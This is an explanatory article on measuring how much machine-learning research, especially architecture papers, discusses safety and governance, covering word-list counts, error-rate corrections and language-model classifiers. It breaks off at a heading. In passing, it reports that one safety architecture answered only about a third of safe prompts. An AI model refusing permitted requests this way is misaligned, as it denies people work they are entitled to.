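# Do AI architecture papers discuss safety and governance? Counting safety vocabulary in machine-learning research

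## What is counted, and in which papers

Bibliometrics is the statistical study of publications, including their number, subjects, authors and citations. Since about 2020, researchers have applied it to the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). They want to know how much research on machine learning (building systems that learn from data) deals with the harm such systems might do, or with governance, meaning the laws, standards and company rules for building and using them. Much machine-learning research appears at a few annual peer-reviewed conferences. The three largest in 2025, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, accepted about 12,300 papers for their main programmes that year, according to a tally that Silva compiled with Serena Oduro in *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026).

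Some of those papers present a new architecture, the structure of layers and connections through which a model processes its input. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in such a paper in 2017. There are three different things one might count to find out whether these papers discuss what could go wrong with the architectures they present.

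### Three quantities

The safety share is the number of papers whose main subject is safety, divided by the number of papers in the corpus (the set of papers that a study searches or reads). The mention rate is the fraction of papers of a given kind whose authors use safety vocabulary, in the relevant sense, at least once. The own-risk rate is the fraction of capability papers whose authors discuss the risks of their own contribution. Capability papers are those whose main aim is to make systems perform better, more efficiently or more generally.

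Suppose three engineers publish a new attention layer (the part of a transformer that relates each word to the others) that lets a language model process a whole archive of documents with half the usual memory. Their abstract is about memory and speed. One table gives the model's score on a toxicity benchmark, a test of how often it produces abusive text, without comment. The paper counts towards the mention rate because it includes that score, but it isn't about safety, so it adds nothing to the safety share. It also adds nothing to the own-risk rate, because the engineers don't consider what people might do with a model that can process archives using less memory. If they added two sentences on the last page about searching intercepted mail, the paper would count towards the own-risk rate but still not towards the safety share.

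Suppose a corpus has N papers, of which S are about safety and C are about capabilities. Among the capability papers, M use safety vocabulary and R discuss their own risks. The safety share is S/N, the mention rate for capability papers is M/C, and the own-risk rate is R/C. With 1,000 papers, 60 of them about safety and 700 about capabilities, the safety share is 6% whether R is 0 or 700. The mention rate is more useful because it sets an upper limit on the own-risk rate, as long as the word list is broad enough. Authors can hardly discuss a risk without using some word for it, but the list has to include that word.

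The large published counts measure the safety share. Silva used language models to sort 69,290 papers by main focus and ended with 2,182 safety papers, or 3.1%. In the second stage, a model scored how central safety or ethics was to each candidate paper. The study dropped papers that treated it only as a side note, which a mention rate would need to include. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), whose Research Almanac tracks trends in AI research, also doesn't count an article on another topic as a safety article if it only includes a short impact assessment. ETO gives an architecture that needs less training data as an example of work that probably wouldn't count. So it would normally classify an architecture paper with a careful page on misuse the same way as one with no such discussion.

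Nobody seems to have published a large count restricted to architecture papers. Three differently worded searches of arXiv, the main archive of preprints (papers posted without peer review), found none. Abeba Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), comes closest to measuring the own-risk rate. It reports on 100 highly cited machine-learning papers that annotators read and scored, partly on whether each paper mentioned any negative potential. Of these papers, 71% mentioned no societal need or impact. A larger source is *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), a dataset of the passages on possible consequences that NeurIPS required of authors in 2020. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, for instance by stating that the requirement was "not applicable". But the dataset covers every kind of NeurIPS paper, and because the conference required the passages, they don't show how often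 authors raise a risk unprompted.

### Picking out architecture papers

An architecture paper is one whose main contribution is a new or altered model structure, meaning the layers, the connections between them, the routing of data through them, or a memory inside the network. New training data, a new training objective or new software around a finished model doesn't qualify. The reproducibility guidance in the NeurIPS checklist makes a similar distinction, treating a contribution that is "primarily a new model architecture" separately from a new algorithm or a new model. A workable way to find architecture papers among thousands is to read each abstract and include the paper if the abstract describes a new or altered model structure.

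Searching abstracts for the word "architecture" can miss papers that alter a model's structure, so whoever applies the rule has to read for meaning. This is true even of transformer variants, which ought to be the easy case. Deep networks have residual connections, shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output and so keep the training signal from fading across many layers. Engineers normally run each shortcut around a single layer or block. In *ANCRe*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) allow a shortcut between any two layers and give each one a learned weight, with the weights arriving at any layer summing to one. This adds K(K+1)/2 numbers for K layers, or 300 for a network of 24 layers, and they report training a billion-parameter language model 1.85 times as fast. Their abstract calls the method a "framework" and doesn't use the word "architecture".

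An agent framework is a program wrapped around a language model that lets the model call tools such as a web browser, stores its notes and feeds results back to it. It may well be called an architecture, but it doesn't change the network inside, so the paper fails the rule. The paper is still about capabilities, and its risks may matter more than those of rearranged shortcut connections. Leaving out such papers is a real limitation of asking about architecture papers alone.

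Dataset papers are also excluded. Some present a small new network as a baseline, and the rule, read literally, would include them. The definition excludes them because their main contribution is the data, and the network is there to show what the data are good for.

Some architectures are designed for safety. *Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) splits a small pretrained language model in half and puts a narrow channel between the lower and upper layers. One binary digit in that channel records whether the model has classified the request as safe. The model helps when the digit is 1 and refuses when it is 0, and an operator can read the digit or set it by hand. When the model set the digit, it refused 99.5% of the unsafe prompts in one test but answered only about a third of the safe ones. The paper passes the rule, and it is a safety paper under any definition. A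 handful of such papers would raise the mention rate for architecture papers without showing whether designers of ordinary architectures discuss safety, so it makes sense to report the rate with and without them.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is harder to classify. It concerns mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. Jin and colleagues add new experts to a finished model, train it so that knowledge useful for biological or cyber attacks collects in them, and remove them before public release. In one model, this lowered the score on a test of hazardous biological knowledge by 48.4 points and changed the score on a test of general knowledge by less than 3. The work could count as a change to the model's structure or as a training method that uses extra structure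 temporarily. The rule as stated includes the paper, because the abstract describes new, physically removable experts. A reader who applies "main contribution" strictly could fairly exclude it, because Jin and colleagues propose a method of relocating knowledge. Any study that uses the rule should have two people sort the same sample of abstracts independently, and should publish the cases on which they disagree.

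### Narrow and broad safety

Silva defines safety research narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment (roughly, a system pursuing aims its developers didn't intend), misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Silva takes this definition from the frameworks in which leading AI companies state which dangers would require them to act, and treats the choice of definition as the study's main design decision. Research on robustness, the ability to keep working on noisy or hostile input, counts as safety when the system is a large language model, but goes into a separate class when it is an ordinary image classifier. Research that yields general insight into how models represent things counts as safety, while explanations aimed at people affected by a decision count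 as ethics.

ETO's broad definition covers research focused on making AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects in real-world conditions. This includes work on robustness, explainability, unwanted bias and the testing of deployed systems.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue for the broad meaning. They reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data rather than human extinction. They point out that safety in aviation and medicine grew out of similar engineering, and that a definition centred on existential risk excludes researchers who do such work but don't share the forecasts of catastrophe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)*, an international research agenda, likewise covers both the verification of ordinary systems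 and the assessment of loss-of-control risk. The argument against a broad definition is that it lets general improvements in reliability pass as safety work, which is why Silva puts them in a separate class.

Both positions are defensible for the safety share, as long as the study states which one it takes. For a mention rate, I think the broad meaning is nearly unusable. ETO lists generalization, a model's ability to handle cases it hasn't seen, among the topics of robustness research. Birhane's thesis found that 79% of the 100 influential papers it examined upheld generalization as a value. A word list built on the broad definition could therefore give a rate near 80% even if none of the papers mentioned a harm.

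The boundary between AI safety and the neighbouring field of AI ethics affects what is counted. According to the sketch in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), safety researchers worry about loss of control over very capable systems and treat alignment as a technical property to verify, while ethics researchers study present harms such as discrimination and ask whose values a system serves. Silva found that 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, against 78% of ethics abstracts. If an author warns that their new language model may reproduce racial prejudice, the warning is an ethics remark under the narrow definition of safety, and a search based on that definition would miss it. It should still be counted in the own-risk rate, because the author has discussed a risk of the contribution.

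Governance research falls under both AI ethics and AI safety, so a figure for "safety" alone can't represent safety and governance together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found concern about inadequate governance in both fields. Ethics researchers mostly approach it through liability and accountability, while safety researchers mostly approach it through technical reliability over a system's life. Silva places 183 papers on governance and law under ethics and another 21 on policy and governance under safety. Together they make up 0.3% of the corpus, and counting only the safety class would miss nine tenths of them. ETO includes governance measures that relate to how a system performs but tends to leave out research on public policy.

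### Choosing a corpus

Conference proceedings have a fixed list of accepted papers, which makes the papers easy to identify, but they leave out rejected papers, preprints and most company reports. Studies also differ in which parts of a conference they include. Silva took only the main track of ten conferences and dropped workshops (smaller meetings attached to a conference) and the tracks for datasets and benchmarks, which left many dataset papers unclassified. Roytburg and Miller gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and kept workshop papers, demonstrations and tutorials wherever the proceedings included them. Adding workshops brings in early work, but the same project may be counted twice, once as a workshop paper and again as a full paper.

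Roytburg and Miller decided against searching arXiv for preprints because the papers there are unreviewed and because authors often post a paper while a conference is still considering it, so the same paper could be counted twice. But excluding arXiv can miss safety research, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concede often appears there first. They also acknowledge that their review misses the online forums where parts of the field debate.

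Databases that merge many journals and conferences cover more research. ETO runs its classifier over all the English-language AI articles in one such database, so it misses work in other languages. *AI safety* (2020), an early bibliometric survey, drew on three indexes. It found little on the new subject in Web of Science and plenty in Google Scholar, including preprints, though the quality of that material was very uneven. These searches also return many papers that researchers then have to remove. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found 2,666 papers in two indexes and 117 more by following citations, and kept 383.

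Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assembled 1,780 safety papers, partly from the websites of selected laboratories and researchers. This corpus suits a comparison of topics, but it can't be used to calculate what share of papers are about safety because it contains no other papers. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) examines what share of each AI company's published research is about safety, so it excludes research the companies haven't published.

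A small sample of highly cited papers, like the one in *Automating Ambiguity*, makes it practical to read every paper closely. But if influential authors write about consequences differently from other authors, the sample will reflect only how the influential ones write.

### Abstract or full text

Most large counts use titles and abstracts, which are short, easy to collect and similar in form across conferences. This works fairly well for the safety share, since authors normally state their main subject in the abstract, but badly for the other two quantities. The engineers with the new attention layer put their toxicity score in a table and their worry about intercepted mail on the last page, so a study of abstracts would miss both. Silva describes the resulting figures as a record of what each field chooses to put forward, and abstracts can support little more than that.

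Searching the full text finds those passages but also produces false hits. Some come from reference lists, since a paper can cite an article with "AI safety" in its title without discussing safety. The conference checklist is a worse source because the same text appears in many papers. The abstract of Zhang and colleagues' paper contains no safety vocabulary, but the checklist at the back contains "disinformation", "surveillance" and "misuse", all in guidance that NeurIPS wrote. A program that searched the whole file would count the paper as discussing misuse because of the conference's text.

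Deleting the printed guidance leaves the authors' answers, which can also contain the word "risk". One question is about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Zhang and colleagues reply that they study generic architectural learning and aren't releasing particular models "with risks for misuse". *Neuronal Self-Adaptation Enhances Capacity and Robustness of Representation in Spiking Neural Networks* (2026), a paper on networks modelled on the firing of nerve cells, answers only "The paper poses no such risks." A word search counts both answers as mentions of risk, but they are denials. A study should record them separately, because an author who considered the question and answered no differs from one who never encountered it.

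Discussion of broader impacts may also be in an appendix. Zhang and colleagues answer yes to the checklist's question about broader impacts and refer the reader to an appendix that covers positive and negative effects. A search of only the main text would wrongly record that the paper doesn't discuss them. A "Limitations" section is a poorer place to look. *REAL ML* (2022), a guide for researchers writing such sections, distinguishes limitations, which threaten the validity of a paper's conclusions, from broader impacts, which result from using the research. The limitation that Zhang and colleagues report, that their theory covers only deep linear networks, concerns the mathematics rather than possible harm.

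## Counting papers with word lists

The easiest way to estimate a safety share or a mention rate is to count the papers that contain words from a chosen list. A short program can do this for millions of abstracts, and anyone who uses the same list on the same corpus gets the same number. The early counts relied on word lists, and at least one prominent annual count still does.

### The procedure

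The researcher first lists the words to search for, which may come from a policy document, earlier studies or the topics in conference calls for papers. In a trial run, some words usually return mostly irrelevant papers, and the researcher drops those words.

The program next normalises word forms, so that it treats "Safety" and "safety", or "ethic" and "ethics", as one word. Many programs cut each word back to a stem. This finds more papers but can produce false matches. The stem "harm" may also match "harmonic", and a program that looks for the letters "law" anywhere will find them in "flaw". The program then searches the title, abstract or full text of each paper and records whether at least one listed word occurs there. A matching paper counts once, however many matches it has. Finally, the researcher divides the number of matching papers by the number of all papers in the corpus for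 that year.

Suppose a conference accepts 2,000 papers. "Safety" occurs in 90 of the abstracts, "privacy" in 70, and both words in 20. The number of matching papers is 90 + 70 − 20 = 140, or 7% of the total. Adding the two word counts would give 160, because the 20 papers with both words would be counted twice. Failing to divide by the total number of papers would be a larger error, because AI conferences have grown so quickly that the raw count of almost any word rises from year to year, whether or not interest in the subject does.

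### Early counts and the current one

Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, searched the titles of 110,108 papers from conferences and journals in AI, robotics and general computer science, going back to the early 1980s. Their list had 28 words, among them "ethics", "privacy", "accountability", "racist", "unemployment" and "fooling". It didn't include "safety", "fairness" or "risk". They had begun with a longer list and struck out "control", which in robotics usually refers to control systems, and "social", which mostly came from "social networks". They then removed matching papers unrelated to ethics by hand. For comparison, they also searched for a list of classical AI terms such as "planning" and a list of fashionable ones such as "deep learning", and both matched far more titles.

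Matches became more frequent at AAAI and IJCAI, two general AI conferences, but never exceeded about 12 per thousand titles in any five-year period. Prates and colleagues called the trend inconclusive for NIPS (the old name of NeurIPS) and ICML. Over the whole period, they found 16 matches among 6,509 NIPS papers and 7 among 3,568 ICML papers, with no more than three in any year at either conference. With yearly counts this low, a couple of extra titles containing "privacy" could have created or removed a trend.

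Some of their other figures are puzzling. For a group of IEEE journals on subjects such as neural networks, fuzzy systems and speech, they list 33 matches in 1992, or 0.32 per paper. A third of the titles in such journals can hardly have been about ethics, so either many false matches survived the hand check or the table contains an error. They also found that an ethics word in an abstract had only an 11.5% chance of also appearing in the title, which suggests that titles miss most of the ethics words in abstracts. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that the frequencies hardly changed when they searched abstracts at AAAI and NIPS.

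The same group supplied counts up to 2019 for the *2021 AI Index Report* (2021), part of an annual collection of AI statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The number of matching titles rose markedly after 2015, but the average per paper stayed low. The report also contains a second list of ethics keywords, used as definitions in a survey of university courses. Only four of its 16 entries ("accountability", "ethics", "privacy" and "security") are also among the 28 ethics keywords used by Prates and colleagues. Another entry, "uncertainty", is on their list of classical AI terms instead.

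In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic tried to limit false matches by writing a separate query for each topic, often requiring several words together. For value alignment, a paper had to contain "value alignment" or "alignment problem", and also "artificial" and "ethics". They adjusted the queries in the Scopus index until about 90% of the results they sampled were on topic, a measure they called purity. For some topics, such as verifiability, they couldn't find a query that worked. The results covered 1985 to 2019. Work on AI ethics grew steadily from 2003 and much faster from 2010, but there was almost nothing on AI policy before 2018.

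These are raw counts, not shares of all AI papers, and Juric and colleagues list the growing number of publication outlets as one of their limitations. High purity also doesn't show how many relevant papers the queries missed. They would miss, for example, a technical paper on value alignment that doesn't contain the word "ethics".

The AI Index still uses keywords to count papers. *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's latest edition, covers six conferences and four topics: privacy and data governance, fairness and bias, transparency and explainability, and security and safety. It reports 329 responsible-AI papers in 2019, 1,278 in 2024 and 1,521 in 2025. The four topic totals for 2025 add up to 1,756 because some papers belong to more than one topic, but the overall count includes each paper only once.

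These papers made up about 8% of all accepted papers at AAAI, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2025, a share that Stanford HAI describes as flat since 2019. Their number more than quadrupled largely because the conferences grew. AAAI is an exception, since its share fell from around 13% to 8% in a single year.

### The CSET study of 13 keywords

None of these counts shows how often a matching paper is about the subject. Probasco, Toney and Curlee (2023), at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre, examined this in *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*. The title refers to a character in *The Princess Bride* who tells another that a word he keeps using doesn't mean what he thinks it means. The researchers suspected that policymakers and engineers had the same problem.

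Probasco and colleagues took their words from the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST that lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI. Two of these, "valid" and "accurate", were useless as search terms because nearly all AI researchers aim for valid and accurate results. A search for "accurate" returned papers on predicting house prices. The team dropped both words, added "trust", and ended with 13 keywords, counting pairs such as "safe" and "safety" as one. They searched the titles and abstracts of 2,324,124 English-language AI papers from 2010 to 2021. At least one keyword occurred in 322,209 of them, or 14%. The number of these papers grew faster than AI research as a whole, especially after 2016.

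Of the matching papers, 88% contained only one of the 13 keywords. A single keyword therefore usually determined whether a paper counted, and one badly chosen keyword could add thousands of papers.

Probasco and colleagues then read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers of 2021 for each keyword, 650 in all. For eight of the keywords, including "privacy", "fairness" and "robustness", most papers used the word in roughly NIST's sense. The other five caused more trouble:

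| Keyword | Papers using it in NIST's sense | Typical other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | More than half | AI that makes something else more reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine |
| Resilience | Two-thirds | AI for resilient supply chains, or for monitoring the resilience of pigs |
| Safety | About half | AI for safer construction, medicine or manufacturing |
| Security | About a third | AI for cybersecurity, and passing mentions of things like food security |
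| Bias | About a third | "Inductive bias" and the "weights and biases" of a network |

Most of the false hits in the table come from papers about using AI to make something else safe, secure or reliable, such as a paper on detecting whether workers are wearing safety helmets. "Bias" is different because the word also has a technical meaning. The study's executive summary reports an even split among researchers between the two meanings, but its detailed account puts nearly two-thirds on the technical one.

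The table probably makes the word list look more accurate than it is. Probasco and colleagues accepted a paper as using "reliability" in NIST's sense if its abstract claimed that the method gave reliable results, which no sensible definition would count as enough to make it a safety paper. They acknowledge, however, that the most cited papers may differ from the rest. They also warn that the 14% measures the appearance of words, not the number of papers devoted to trustworthy AI.

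### Words with two senses

The problem is likely to be worse in a corpus of architecture papers, because much safety vocabulary also has a technical meaning in network design. "Inductive bias", which designers discuss often, refers to the assumptions built into a model by its structure. The structure of a convolutional network, for example, includes the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. "Bias" is also the name of the constant that a unit in a network adds to its input.

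"Alignment" also has several senses outside safety research. In machine translation it means pairing words in one language with words in another, in biology it means lining up genetic sequences, and in models that handle both pictures and text it means giving an image and its caption similar internal representations. A paper on a new image-and-text architecture could contain the word twenty times without any reference to safety.

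"Robust" can describe a model that withstands deliberate attack, a statistical method that tolerates outliers, or a result that held up in several experiments. "Safe" may describe a robot that avoids hitting people, but in optimisation a "safe" screening rule discards only variables that provably can't affect the solution. In learning theory, "risk" means a model's expected error, so "empirical risk minimisation" is a name for ordinary training. The word "law", which Prates and colleagues had on their list, would now match papers on scaling laws, the regularities that relate a model's size and training data to its performance.

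A researcher can search for phrases such as "AI safety", exclude phrases such as "inductive bias", or require a second word nearby, as Juric and colleagues did. Each method removes false hits but also loses some relevant papers. A researcher can also use a broad word list only as a first filter and have people or language models judge the papers that pass it.

### From the count to the true share

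Two error rates determine how far a count is from the truth. Sensitivity is the fraction of relevant papers that the search catches. Specificity is the fraction of irrelevant papers that it correctly leaves out. Write p for the true share of relevant papers, s for sensitivity and c for specificity. The observed share q is then

q = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

where s × p covers the relevant papers that match, and (1 − c) × (1 − p) covers the irrelevant papers that match anyway.

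In a corpus of 10,000 papers, 2% of which are relevant, a search with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity catches 160 of the 200 relevant papers. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 irrelevant ones, which is 490. The search therefore returns 650 papers, or 6.5% of the corpus, more than three times the true share, and about three quarters of the hits are false. Irrelevant papers outnumber relevant ones by 49 to 1, so even a 5% error rate among them produces more false hits than there are relevant papers.

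Solving the equation for p gives

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

as long as s and c add up to more than 1. In the example this is 0.015 / 0.75, or 2%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

For a rare subject, the estimated share depends heavily on specificity. If the true specificity were 94%, an observed 6.5% would imply a true share of only 0.7%, and at 96% it would imply 3.3%. At 93% the formula gives a negative share, so that value must be wrong. Sensitivity matters much less, since changing it to 70% or 90% moves the estimate only to 2.3% or 1.8%.

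Measuring specificity to within one percentage point would mean reading roughly 1,800 irrelevant papers. It takes less work to read a sample of the hits and estimate their purity, the share that are relevant. Purity times the observed share gives the share of all papers that are both relevant and caught, so the true share is also q × purity / s. In the example, the purity is 160/650, or about 25%. If a researcher read 200 of the hits and found 49 relevant, the estimated true share would be between about 1.5% and 2.5%, provided the sensitivity was 80%.

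Sensitivity is harder to measure. The 40 relevant papers the search missed are among 9,350 papers without a match, so a random sample of 1,000 of those would contain about four relevant papers. This may be why researchers who check their word lists, such as Juric and colleagues, tend to check only the hits.

The two error rates help explain why word counts on overlapping subjects give such different figures. Prates and colleagues searched only titles and removed false matches by hand, which kept specificity high and sensitivity low. Their matches amount to about 0.25% of NIPS papers. Probasco and colleagues searched abstracts for common words and got 14%. The two studies also covered different corpora and periods, so method doesn't explain the whole gap, but it would be a mistake to read the gap as a difference in how much researchers care.

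Error rates from one corpus can't safely be applied to another. Suppose 2% of architecture papers and 2% of papers in general discuss safety, and the word list has 80% sensitivity for both groups, but phrases like "inductive bias" lower its specificity from 95% for papers in general to 85% for architecture papers. The list would then flag 16% of architecture papers and 6.5% of papers in general. Someone comparing the two figures would wrongly conclude that architecture papers discuss safety unusually often, when the difference came entirely from their technical vocabulary.

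### Papers that a word list misses

The opposite error occurs when authors discuss a harm without using any listed word. The engineers with the new attention layer might write that "police could use this layer to search intercepted mail", which describes a serious misuse but contains none of the 13 CSET keywords.

CSET's second study, *Who Cares About Trust?* (Toney and Probasco, 2023), used citations to find such papers. It used a map of science that groups papers into clusters if citations link them closely. Toney and Probasco found 18 clusters in which at least a quarter of the papers contained one of the 13 keywords. These covered subjects such as adversarial attacks (inputs altered to make a model go wrong), explainable AI and algorithmic fairness. They then looked at the titles of the central papers in each cluster. All of these papers were relevant, including those without a keyword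 in the title.

*Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, which drew attention to adversarial examples in 2013, is one of the most cited papers within these clusters. Its title contains no safety words, and it matched only one of the 13 CSET keywords, "interpretable". A list limited to "safety", "security" and "robustness" would therefore have missed a founding paper of research on attacks.

The clusters also showed which keywords are specific to a subject. "Reliability" appeared in 15,103 clusters and "safety" in 9,120, while "fairness" appeared in 958 and "accountability" in 608. A word that appears in thousands of unrelated research areas is probably a general term of praise or a standard measure of performance, so a researcher building a list could use these counts to find the words that most need checking.

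The current AI Index offers a rough test of sensitivity, though Stanford HAI doesn't present it as one. Two of its six conferences, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society), specialize in responsible AI. If nearly all their papers concern responsible AI, a good word list should match nearly all of them. The AI Index classes 67% of FAccT papers and 55% of AIES papers as responsible AI. Some of the rest may fall outside its four topics, but many are probably relevant papers that the list failed to match.

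If the sensitivity is the same as the FAccT figure, the 8% at the general conferences would correspond to a true share of about 12% with no false hits, or about 5% with a specificity of 95%. Sensitivity may be lower at general conferences, where authors write for a different audience, which would raise both estimates.

### When the vocabulary changes

If a flawed list has the same error rates every year, it still shows the direction of a trend but understates its size. With the error rates in the worked example, if the true share doubled from 2% to 4%, the counted share would rise only from 6.5% to 8%.

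The error rates can change over time, however. Suppose the true share stays at 2% while more authors write about "alignment" between images and text, and specificity falls from 95% to 93%. The count then rises from 6.5% to about 8.5%, a bigger increase than the real doubling produced. The count can also fall while the true share grows. If safety researchers start to write about "jailbreaks", "guardrails" and "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), an older list will miss more of their papers. If sensitivity drops from 80% to 50% while the true share grows from 2% to 3%, the count falls slightly, to about 6.4%.

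Toney and Probasco's clusters suggest that such shifts occur. In the cluster on adversarial attacks, which grew quickly from about 2017, the share of papers with one of the 13 keywords rose from 25% to 57%. In the cluster on federated learning, a way of training a model without gathering the data in one place, it rose from 24% to 45%. If research on adversarial attacks had stayed at 1% of all AI papers, its contribution to a keyword count would still have more than doubled, from 0.25% to 0.57% of all AI papers.

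Fashion may not explain the whole rise. Researchers who began by breaking models may have turned to making them robust, which would be a real change of subject. Toney and Probasco also selected clusters for their high proportion of keyword papers, so they were more likely to pick ones where that proportion had risen.

Conferences can also change the vocabulary. Authors who submit to AAAI have to choose from its official keywords. Probasco and colleagues counted two trustworthy-AI terms among these keywords in 2019, five in 2020 and ten in 2021, when AAAI added "safety", "fairness" and "bias". A search of the keyword field would show a jump in those years even if authors had written the same papers. None of 11 leading conferences used "fairness" in its call for papers in 2019, but seven did in 2021. Authors who want their work accepted have an obvious reason to echo such a call in their abstracts,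 although the conferences may equally have been responding to papers they were already receiving.

To tell a change of subject from a change of wording, researchers need to estimate the search's error rates separately for early and late years. That means having people read papers from both periods, including papers without a match, and comparing their judgements with the search results. Birhane and colleagues ran a similar test of keyword search against papers they had annotated by hand. A quicker check is to repeat the count with each word left out in turn. If the trend disappears without "bias" or "alignment", researchers can start by reading the papers that matched that word.

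## Classifying papers with language models

Language models can distinguish the senses of words like "alignment" and "bias" because they take the surrounding words into account. Silva gives this as the reason for using one instead of a keyword search. People can also distinguish these senses, but one person reading Silva's 69,290 abstracts at one a minute would need more than half a year of full-time work.

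Roytburg and Miller began with word lists and found them too inaccurate to use alone. They compiled 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "disparate impact", from surveys of the two fields. They tested the lists on 225 papers, 75 each on safety, ethics and unrelated topics. The lists caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41% for safety and 56% for ethics.

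The first two figures probably overstate performance, because the safety and ethics papers came from the same surveys as the keywords. The false-positive rates can't hold for the whole corpus, because only 13% of NeurIPS papers matched any keyword. The test may have counted ethics papers with a safety keyword as false positives.

### Learning from labelled articles

ETO's method falls between a word list and a language model. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one as relevant to AI safety or not. They then wrote 83 rough rules that vote on whether an article is relevant, 69 of which look for keywords, text patterns or dates. ETO kept only rules that were right at least 74% of the time when they marked an article as relevant. It used the votes to provisionally label a larger set of articles, including 15,000 that nobody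 had read, and trained a simple statistical model on those labels. Keywords therefore still strongly influence the result, but no single keyword decides it.

In a test against the staff's labels, 73.1% of the articles the classifier flagged were relevant, and it caught 79.8% of the relevant ones. ETO's published scores imply that about 31% of the test articles were relevant. The proportion in AI research as a whole is surely much lower, so the 73.1% may not hold for ETO's published counts. However, most irrelevant articles in the full corpus are probably further from the subject and easier to reject.

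People also found the definition hard to apply. When other researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles, they agreed with the first label only 75% of the time. The classifier matched the staff's labels on about 85% of the test articles, as estimated from its scores, so it may have learned one group's labelling habits.

The definition is difficult to apply to architecture papers. ETO includes robustness research, but considers a paper less likely to qualify if it relies on benchmark gains to show its value. An abstract about a new layer that raises benchmark scores on blurred photographs fits both descriptions.

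For two newer subjects, large language models and computer chips, ETO has switched to a generative model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model first summarises the abstract in one sentence and then classifies the summary. This method needs far fewer hand-labelled articles, because the researchers describe the category in written instructions and need examples only to improve and test those instructions. ETO's safety labels still come from the older classifier.

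### Written instructions

Roytburg and Miller also put their definition into a prompt for a language model, but they kept the keywords as a first filter. Of 102,329 papers, 11,831 matched at least one keyword. Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified these by title and abstract, in batches of eight, according to whether their main topic was AI safety or AI ethics. The prompt excluded papers that merely applied AI to another field, and datasets or surveys that contributed nothing new to safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers.

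The model rejected 47% of the matching papers from NeurIPS but only 2% of those from ICLR, although the two conferences publish similar research. Roytburg and Miller don't explain the gap, which might reflect a difference in how they processed the two collections. The gap would matter to anyone comparing the conferences.

Roytburg and Miller use the language model to remove irrelevant papers, but they label the remaining papers as safety or ethics by counting keywords. They divide a paper's safety keyword matches by all its keyword matches, so a score of 1 means pure safety and 0 means pure ethics. Ambiguous keywords can therefore still affect the labels. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", so if an abstract on gender bias in hiring software contains "gender bias" and "validation" and no other keyword, the paper scores 0.5 and counts as mixed.

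*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) describes the AI Safety Research Tracker, which uses a language model rather than keywords to find safety papers. DeepSeek V4 Flash reads the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 and assigns each paper to one of four classes: frontier safety and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. Each safety paper also gets one of 17 topics and a score on a seven-point scale for how centrally it addresses safety.

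The creators publish the prompts and the model's stated reason for each label, so readers can dispute individual decisions. But they don't report how often the labels match those of human readers or a second model. They revised the prompt until the results seemed fair by their own criteria. They also considered scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models did this poorly and that people sometimes disagreed with one another.

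### A borderline abstract in two stages

Silva uses four classes with nearly the same names, but divides the work into two stages. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first screens every abstract by its main focus. If a paper might belong under safety or ethics but might also belong under reliability or general machine learning, the model must choose safety or ethics and record low confidence, because the second stage can remove a paper kept by mistake but can't recover one that was dropped. The screen kept 8,374 papers, 3,172 of them as safety. A variant of the same model then reads only the kept papers, using a prompt of about 4,100 words with worked examples of difficult cases. This costs about 81% less than using the long prompt on the whole corpus.

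Suppose an abstract presents a new router for mixture-of-experts language models that cuts training time by a third. Its last sentence adds that the router sends most requests for dangerous information to the same two experts, "which may help developers locate unsafe behaviour". The main contribution is speed, so the paper looks like general machine learning. But Silva counts general insight into how models work as safety research, and the finding about the two experts provides some. If the screening model is uncertain, it must label the paper as safety, which sends it to the second stage.

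At that step, the model scores how central safety is to the paper: 1 for a side note, 2 for a goal equal to the others, and 3 for the primary goal. The router paper should get a 1 because its goal is to reduce training time, and this score would exclude it from the study. If half its abstract were about the two experts, it would probably get a 2 and count as a safety paper, the same as a paper entirely about safety.

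The screening prompt already requires safety or ethics to be at least an equal goal. The second stage therefore repeats much the same question, with longer instructions and some room for the model to reason before answering. This stage removed 990 of the 3,172 safety candidates (31%), but it can't move a paper between classes. The model can record an objection that a safety candidate belongs under ethics, but Silva keeps the original class.

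### Agreement beyond chance

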